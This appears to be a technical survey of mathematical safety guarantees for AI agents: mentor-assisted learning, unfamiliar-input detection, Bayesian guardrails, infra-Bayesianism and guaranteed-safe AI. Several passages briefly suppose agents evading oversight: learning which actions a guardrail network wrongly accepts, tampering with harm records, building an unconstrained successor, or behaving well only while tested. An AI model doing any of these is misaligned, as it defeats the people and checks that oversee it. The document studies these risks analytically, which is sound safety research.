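| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 0.93 |

An agent in ten dimensions asks for help at more than half of its steps. With the theorem's settings, the random requests alone average 534,000, so this is not just a loose upper limit. A robot arm with six joints already has 12 dimensions, six for joint positions and six for joint speeds.

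The request rate falls very slowly. In one dimension, the formula gives one request in ten steps after 10,000 steps. In ten dimensions, reaching that rate takes 10²² steps, or about 300 billion years at 1,000 decisions a second. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when the dimension n is large.

The catastrophe bound is also multiplied by two factors that the table leaves out, L and roughly d·log T, where d is the VC dimension of the policy class. Even with L and d both equal to 1, this raises the bound from 0.03 to about 0.4 in one dimension and from 0.53 to about 7 in ten dimensions. The second bound is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

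The agent makes most of its requests to the mentor because it has to cover the state space with examples. An algorithm that Ortner and Ryabko published in 2012 has a regret bound with the same exponent, even though it assumes that every error can be repaired. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, which could reduce the number of requests considerably, but their theorem doesn't cover this.

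### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| The mentor answers every request before the agent acts | Somebody is always available, paying attention and fast enough |
| The mentor follows one fixed policy | The same situation gets the same answer, even at the end of a long shift |
| The agent knows a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's | Developers can define a simple enough set of rules that contains everything the mentor would do |
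| The agent observes the full state | No hidden fact, such as ice under snow, affects what is safe |
| Local generalization holds | Advice that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar ones |
| The agent measures distances between states perfectly | It recognizes every unfamiliar situation |
| New states are not too concentrated on particular cases | The environment doesn't keep steering the agent towards the states it is most likely to get wrong |

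The last assumption is unnecessary if the policy class meets a stricter standard of simplicity, a finite Littlestone dimension, which guarantees that some learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an opponent picks every state. But some very simple classes don't meet this standard, including the braking rules above if x can be any real number.

A class of policies rich enough to include a surgeon's decisions might have an enormous d, or one that nobody could calculate. The algorithm also has to compute a large list of policies that approximates the whole class, which takes a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

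Even if every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor. It doesn't guarantee that the agent is any safer. Consider a mentor whose actions cause a catastrophe once in a million steps on average. The mentor gets through a million steps with a probability of about 37 per cent, and an agent that does no better satisfies the theorem perfectly. Plaut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. (Some Bayesian agents can earn more than their mentors, under different assumptions.)

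### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The assumption of perfect distances is the easiest to test, because many researchers work on detecting inputs unlike a system's training data. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of such inputs, which they call a major open problem.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods fail for a basic reason. Some measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, and others measure the uncertainty of the network's prediction. But training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to represent what makes an airplane different from both. The network may represent an airplane much like a dog and classify it as one with high confidence.

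In one test, a network learned to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and a distance-based detector then had to pick out pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Detectors that rely on uncertainty did badly with networks trained on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues set the detectors to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. Detection improved only slowly as the networks got larger. On a hard set of images, the largest network still had an error (1 − AUROC) of more than 5 per cent, even with a detector trained on examples of the kind of images it had to find.

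A developer also cannot just pick the detector with the best published score. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on 17 collections of images. The ranking changed from one collection to another, and every detector accepted more than 80 per cent of unfamiliar images on at least one. A method that combines several signals lowered one detector's average acceptance rate for unfamiliar images from 42.6 to 30.5 per cent. Detectors often score above 0.85 on image benchmarks, but they can do worse on other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) reports that two detectors stayed within about 0.05 of chance on data about materials.

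These failures affect the central step of the proof, because each mistake is guaranteed to add at most L·ε to the risk only if the agent has seen a similar state. If the agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar states and its detector misses 5 per cent of them, it acts in 50 states where the theorem sets no limit on the risk.

Agents that act over time must also notice a change before it matters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. For changes in how the lander responded to its controls, the strongest detector had a trade-off between detection performance and delay.

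### Agents that ask too late

Plaut also helped test the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent jumped over the coin and kept running right, because it had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. The researchers then let it ask a second agent, trained on the new levels, for its next action.

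Help improved the results with every tested method of deciding when to ask. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which action to take mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as the best method based on detecting unusual observations.

The researchers then trained a helper directly on the new levels to see how well asking could work. A version that saw the screen asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A version that saw only the original agent's internal representation asked near ledges, regardless of the coin. Apparently the agent had never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. In such a representation, a level with a coin in the middle and one without may be almost the same distance from everything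 the agent has seen, in which case the check for unfamiliar states would find nothing unusual.

Similar results appeared outside CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods trained on the test conditions did substantially better in ten environments, so the other methods missed useful information.

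Asking for help at random does well partly because it brings in the expert early. It cannot replace detecting dangerous steps when a single error is irreversible, because an agent that asks at a random tenth of its steps will miss about nine in ten of the dangerous ones.

Language models also often fail to ask for information they need. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask for these details, but had to notice that they were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the details, but only 39 per cent when it had to decide what to ask. That 39 per cent was the best result of the four models tested. In the programming tasks, no model found more than half of the missing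 details. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, including on the kind of task it hadn't trained on. Newer models may also do better.

An agent must also decide how sure is sure enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the rule for an agent that wants to minimize expected cost. It should ask whenever its probability of being right is below

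1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for a request, the threshold is 75 per cent. If it is a million times as large, the threshold is 99.9999 per cent, and the agent's estimate of its own reliability has to be accurate to about one part in a million.

The eight models they tested were far from this. Some usually acted even when they were right little more than half the time, while others asked when they were almost certain to be right. The models overestimated their own accuracy in two thirds of the cases. Training on worked examples taught one model the rule, but not how to judge its own accuracy. It applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but made the right choice only about 84 per cent of the time without that figure.

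### Human supervisors

In the game experiments, the mentor was a program that always answered immediately, and in the language-model tasks it was another language model. So none of these results show whether a person would be ready when the agent asked.

Plaut and colleagues propose a backup driver in an autonomous car as one possible mentor. In March 2018, an Uber test car with such a driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

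The car's software had also failed. It detected Herzberg several seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her and never recognized her as a pedestrian. It did not alert the driver until just before the impact. A theorem that assumes timely requests and immediate answers does not cover this case, because the agent asked too late and the mentor was not watching.

A single crash exposes a tension in the guarantee, though it can't show how often supervisors fail. The agent is supposed to ask for help less and less, so the mentor has less to do, yet the proof assumes that the mentor will answer the last request as promptly and as well as the first. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres in each second that the driver takes to look up and understand the situation.

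A company could reduce this problem by having the car stop or slow down while it waits. That works only where waiting is safe, which Theorem 10 doesn't assume.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Without a mentor, an agent might refrain from acting when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first posted October 2025) studies an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. At each step, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to its policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous and positive at one known point, which represents the most familiar situation. An input's distance from that point measures how unfamiliar it is.

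There are two proven limits on what such an agent can achieve. If the average distance of inputs is infinite, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. Caution alone isn't enough either. Suppose that every input lies at a distance of T. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose about L·T at the first attempt. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent can't find out which without trying, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.

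Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius log T around the familiar point. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until it can conclude from the rewards there, with high confidence, that committing does harm. When T, the number of steps, is a million, the radius is about 14. If L is 1, a single error inside the ball can then lose up to roughly 14 times the largest possible gain, which they regard as bad but not catastrophic.

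With inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most proportional to

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(log T)^(n+1) + T·p

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and p is the probability that an input falls outside the ball. This is sublinear, but an agent that always abstains never has a regret above T. Leaving out constants and setting L + σ² to 1, the first term drops below T only after about 25 million steps in one dimension, and after about 10³⁹⁰ steps in ten. Until then, the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm is better than doing nothing.

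The result removes the mentor, but the agent still has to measure unfamiliarity correctly and now also has to know L. Errors in this model are irreversible only relative to a fixed number of steps, because a long enough run of good rewards can make up for any loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying traps that an agent can never leave. They also assume that abstaining is always safe. That is reasonable for a program that recommends loans, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation unless somebody is there to finish it.

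## What follows if the agent's prior contains the truth?

Plaut's agent needs a measure of distance between situations to tell when advice still applies. A Bayesian agent instead relies on its prior, in effect a list of weighted hypotheses about the world, and updates the weights as it learns. Most guarantees for such agents assume realizability, which here means that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true.

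Let w be the starting weight of the true hypothesis. The agent predicts with a weighted average of all its hypotheses, so it gives any series of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Statisticians often score a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The agent's total score is never more than ln(1/w) below that of the true hypothesis, however long it runs. If w is one in a million, ln(1/w) is about 14. If the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, w is 0 and the bound is infinite.

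Because the bound depends on ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment, it can stay small even when a Bayesian agent considers an enormous list of environments. On AIXI's list of all computable environments, an environment with an n-bit program commonly has weight 2⁻ⁿ. If the true environment's program is 1,000 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, but ln(1/w) is only 693. The bound applies only to predictions about actions the agent actually takes, and the first wrong prediction can still be fatal.

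### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids untested actions. The agent selects hypotheses in descending order of weight until they cover a fraction β of the total, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses.

This agent would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, at random according to their weights, and estimates how well the mentor would do if both were true. It hands control to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

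The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists. The environment may contain traps, change over time and depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor from wherever it is, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. It can also do better than the mentor, for example by learning to prefer the larger reward when the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½.

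The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can detect within set limits on computing time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E before it has happened under the mentor's control is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w)

where c is the weight of a certain imaginary environment divided by the weight of the true one. The imaginary environment is identical to the real one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then both make the same predictions, so no observation can change c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps this environment in mind and expects no reward from causing E.

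This reverses the device in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's proof about asymptotically optimal agents, where the untried action might lead to maximum reward forever.

If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and c is 2⁻²⁰, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be less than about 8 × 10⁻³⁹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. This raises w but leaves c unchanged. They give no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor.

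### The imagined loss in Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain similar results with a simpler agent and also give a rate. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L might be 1,000. Once the agent is used to good rewards, trying something new can improve them only slightly but, according to its prior, could bring a reward of −L.

At each step the agent calculates V, the average reward it expects from its best plan, with later rewards counting for less. Control then depends on two rules:

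1. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, which teaches the agent what its mentors can achieve.

Otherwise the agent follows its own best plan, which Ebtekar and Cohen call the optimizing policy.

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on. Then V is at most 1 − p·(L + 1), which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, the agent yields to a mentor if it believes the chance of permanent disaster is at least 0.2 per cent.

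Both kinds of handover eventually become rare. With γ = 0.99, the random rule puts mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 per cent after 10¹² steps. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps with V at or below −1 is at most L·ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), which is about 69 million for the same γ, L = 1,000 and a true environment of 1,000 bits.

### Catastrophes with short descriptions

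Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell, from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, whether E has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

then the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does.

The proof again uses the weights of imaginary environments. In some of them, everything is normal until a short program detects E, after which every reward is −L. Short programs have high weights, so the agent gives this outcome a probability of at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, any action that triggers E has a value of −1 or lower. The optimizing policy is in control only when some action has a higher value, so it chooses that action instead.

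This argument requires only that the prior include the imagined disasters, not the true environment. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's safety bound gets worse as w shrinks, and it holds only with high probability. Neither theorem requires designers to write a description of E, as long as a suitable program exists.

Each extra bit of description doubles the required L. A 50-character program, at 8 bits per character, requires an L of at least 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, even if C is zero. An L of 1,000 is enough only if K(E) and C add up to 9 bits or less. Ebtekar and Cohen don't give a value for C, which depends on the computer that defines the program lengths.

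Recognizing an injured person from camera images and motor commands would take a program far longer than 50 characters. The theorem might still help, because it covers all sufficiently simple events at once. If a robot can hurt someone only after it opens a particular door, and neither it nor a mentor has ever opened that door, a short description of opening the door is enough for the theorem to apply.

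The protection weakens once a mentor has caused the event. If L is 1,000 times the required value, the theorem guarantees that the optimizing policy will not cause any of the first 36 occurrences, but it does not cover later ones.

### How long before the capability bound means anything?

Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step it takes the difference between the future reward the mentor would expect and the future reward the agent expects, counting only cases where the mentor would do better. The theorem limits the sum of the squares of these differences over T steps. The limit has five terms, one of which is

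6·(L + 1)²·T^(2/3)

Each difference is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T. This term alone is larger than T until T exceeds 216·(L + 1)⁶, so the theorem rules out nothing before then. For L = 1,000, this threshold is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, or 7 billion years at 1,000 decisions a second. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles L, which multiplies the number of steps required by about 64.

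Another term in the bound contains ln(1/w). With a single mentor and a true environment of 1,000 bits, including this term makes the wait about 100 million times longer still. These figures come from the bound, and the agent might match its mentors much sooner.

One inequality in the proof is also too strong as printed. It limits the sum of the squared errors in the agent's predictions of its entire future to ln(1/w). Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses agree for 100 steps and then differ. At each of those steps, the agent gives half its weight to the wrong future, so the squared errors add up to at least 25, but ln(1/w) is only 0.69. The inequality does hold for predictions of the next step. Since distant rewards count for little, this mistake probably affects the size of the bound more than its rate of growth.

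The capability theorem compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's present situation, as γ-regret does, so it does not protect the agent from traps. That protection has to come from the safety theorem and from mentors who avoid traps.

Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limits. No computer can calculate the agent's prior, and a version with time limits on the hypotheses would still be very slow. The agent also avoids good novelty along with bad, so if an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never reach it. The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. (Whether human mentors are that reliable is a separate problem.)

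Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop that successor. Building a successor would be a new event, but the theorem rules it out only if the event's description is short enough for the chosen L.

### Kosoy's sane advisor

A shorter list of hypotheses avoids some of these problems. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and how an advisor behaves in it.

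The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that it takes an optimal action with probability above ε. An advisor who chooses at random among the safe actions can qualify. The agent can therefore do much better than its advisor, which Plaut's theorem doesn't guarantee. Regret is measured against the best possible policy from the start, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

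The agent draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not removed. If so, the action is safe, because the true hypothesis is one of those checked and a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the advisor acts instead. The agent removes hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold, and the bound accounts for the chance that it removes the true one.

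On a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is less than a constant times

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ))^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and τ reflects the cost of errors that can be repaired. The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and the constant set to 1, the bound drops below 1 only for horizons longer than about 460 million steps. With 100 hypotheses it takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ steps.

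The number of requests for help grows much more slowly, as the fourth root of the horizon. But the regret bound grows faster than N^(3/2), so it lacks the slow growth of a logarithmic bound. Kosoy expects other kinds of bound to be possible, such as one based on the number of states.

### A guardrail based on plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a set of theories to judge actions that another system proposes. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to an action, and a guardrail can block the action if the weighted average of these probabilities is too high. But the average can be low even when the true theory predicts a serious risk, if that theory has little weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.

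The first theorem in "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the true theory has positive prior weight. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm never underestimates the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a user can't tell when the guarantee starts to hold.

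Data from an agent's own actions aren't independent, because each action affects what the agent sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a fact that Cohen and Hutter also relied on: with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. If

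α < δ·w

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept. The highest probability of harm among them is then at least as high as the true one.

An experiment tested this in a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally weighted possibilities for the rewards. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. For δ = 0.01, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00001. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail based on the simple average, which has no such guarantee. The guarantee is therefore weak or absent for most of the useful settings.

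The data contain records of harm, which can differ from the harm itself. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them. A small α keeps both, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering is harm under the true theory. If tampering succeeds once, the new data favour the wrong theory, which predicts the records rather than the harm.

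Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the weights efficiently and, if a neural network estimates the weights, how to correct for its errors. An agent that proposes many actions might learn which ones the network wrongly accepts.

### When every hypothesis is false

Cohen and Hutter consider realizability harmless if the list includes every computable environment, but nobody can run an agent with that list. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, since the physical world is far more complex than the agent. For an agent in the physical world, then, a designer probably cannot have a list that is both likely to contain the truth and usable by a computer.

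If the data are independent and no theory on the list is true, the weight moves to the theories that predict best on average, as Bengio and colleagues note. These can be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose that at each step a fair coin is tossed and, independently, an accident happens with probability one in a million. Theory A is right about the coin but puts the accident at one in a billion. Theory B is right about the accident but gives heads a probability of 0.51. After 100,000 steps, most likely without an accident, the data typically favour A by more than 100 million to one. A guardrail that relied on A would underestimate the probability of an accident by a factor of a thousand, and more data of the same kind would shift still more weight to A.

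One response to a prior that may omit the truth is to add new hypotheses during learning. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that a proposal of this kind by Wenmackers and Romeijn loses the usual guarantee of converging to the true hypothesis. The paper offers a revised version that keeps a form of this guarantee, though someone must still think of the true hypothesis at some point.

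### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed another response, infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for problems where realizability fails. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no weights to these distributions and plans for the worst one.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average payout probability of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first machine has been paying better, because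 the mechanism might lower that machine's probability after the switch.

Realizability is a weaker assumption when a hypothesis can be true without being complete. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot's hypothesis gives ordinary probabilities for the robot's own movements but only a set of possibilities for what people will do. If someone acts in a way the set excludes, the hypothesis is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

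Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds that grow roughly as √T for some problems of this kind, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) has a similar result for a simpler setting. Regret here is the shortfall from the best worst-case value. An agent that could guarantee 0.4 and earns 0.4 has no regret, even if another choice would have earned 0.7. The worst-case value remains available in every round, whatever the agent did before, so these theorems don't cover traps. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

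Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for very small problems. They tested it on two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In risky worlds, that machine also sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two cases.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
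|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The Bayesian agent with the 65 per cent catastrophe rate had a prior that contained the truth. It gave risky worlds a weight of 1 per cent, which adds only about 4.6 to ln(1/w). A bound that small would look excellent for prediction, but the agent kept playing the dangerous machine because it had not yet learned enough to stop.

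The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this, but in mostly safe worlds its regret was roughly 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian agent. It also had advance information about the kind of trap it would face. Aryal and colleagues report that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

A different approach is to prove safety relative to the agent's beliefs. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system to approximate Bayesian probabilities without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm when deployed behind a guardrail, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. The theorem defines harm using the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the prior and the data. Those probabilities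 may be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover hazards they underestimate.

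## Can a proof about a world model make an AI system safe?

The hypotheses of a Bayesian agent are part of the agent, so outsiders may never notice a bad one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose keeping the description of the world outside the AI system, where engineers and regulators can examine it. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which predicts how the AI system's outputs will affect the world
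- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. A verifier can check each output, such as a plan or a computer program, and block any that it can't show to be safe, so the guarantee doesn't have to cover the inside of a neural network. This is an advantage because existing tools can prove very little about networks as large as today's language models.

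Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate for highly capable AI. Tests can miss failures, and a system that recognizes a test might behave well only until the test ends. Test results also apply only to conditions similar to those tested. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering knowledge later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

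### Grading the components

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component, starting from 0:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
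| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
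| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

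The grades reflect how much safety an option would provide if it worked, so a high grade doesn't mean anyone knows how to build it. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. But a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would only prove something about a simulator that nobody understands.

A world model at level 4 leaves out detail but covers everything that could happen. For example, a model in which a car takes between 40 and 60 metres to stop is sound if every stop that physics allows falls within that range. Level 5 needs no world model, but it can't support guarantees about the consequences of actions, since any action is harmful in some possible world. It works for properties of the outputs themselves, such as a list being in order.

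Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels, with stronger models of its own machinery than of people. They suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, as Appel and Kosoy's household robot does, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Choosing the right set is hard. If it includes pedestrians who jump in front of cars without warning, nobody can prove a moving car safe, but if it excludes them, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who does jump.

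The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy is proved safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller making ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. For a 99 per cent probability of safety over that time, ε has to be about one in 100 million. The verifier can't supply this number, which has to come from data or expert judgement, like the bound B on an agent's starting model in Vignola and colleagues' work.

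### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, went further in 2023. They argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary of the plan, sensors, memory chips and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specifications and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and build the proofs for those systems from the proofs for the parts.

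Conventional verified programs would replace neural networks in some systems or in their most important parts. AI could write these programs directly, or tools could extract the algorithm a trained network has learned and turn it into code.

Some of the proposed products are much simpler than a safe AGI, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues regard these as easy early targets that would be useful even if the more ambitious plans failed.

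The hardware proofs are aimed at a real weakness, since attackers have broken into verified systems through the physical properties of their chips. But VIPER's project leader accepted that nobody can claim a strict mathematical proof of a physical device.

### Is the physical world too complicated?

Critics of these proposals point out that nobody has such a proof for any physical system today. Nobody has proved, for example, that a DNA synthesizer can't make smallpox or that a drone can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so their absence suggests that they are very hard to produce.

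Engineers can prove properties of software. They used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

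Advocates answer that approximate models already give reliable results, since bridges stand for decades although nobody simulates their atoms. A proof also lets anyone check that a design follows the engineering rules without trusting the engineer, which is a real benefit. But the rules for bridges came partly from experience with bridges that collapsed. There is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, and some of their failures might be irreversible.

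The disagreement about DNA depends on which property the proof has to establish. Critics argue that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

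*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes both a restricted synthesizer and a "bioengineering agent" that would verify that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a limit. Defenders describe only the first when they reply that the proposal was to stop machines from making certain pathogens. The synthesizer needs software that compares each order with a list. That software is a realistic target for a proof, but the list won't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of. The agent needs a model of the biology, and the critics are right that nobody has an adequate one. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

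They also argue more generally that a dangerous AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This doesn't quite follow. Someone planning a theft has to predict only what the plan depends on, but a proof that the plan is harmless has to cover every relevant side effect. The dangerous system's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

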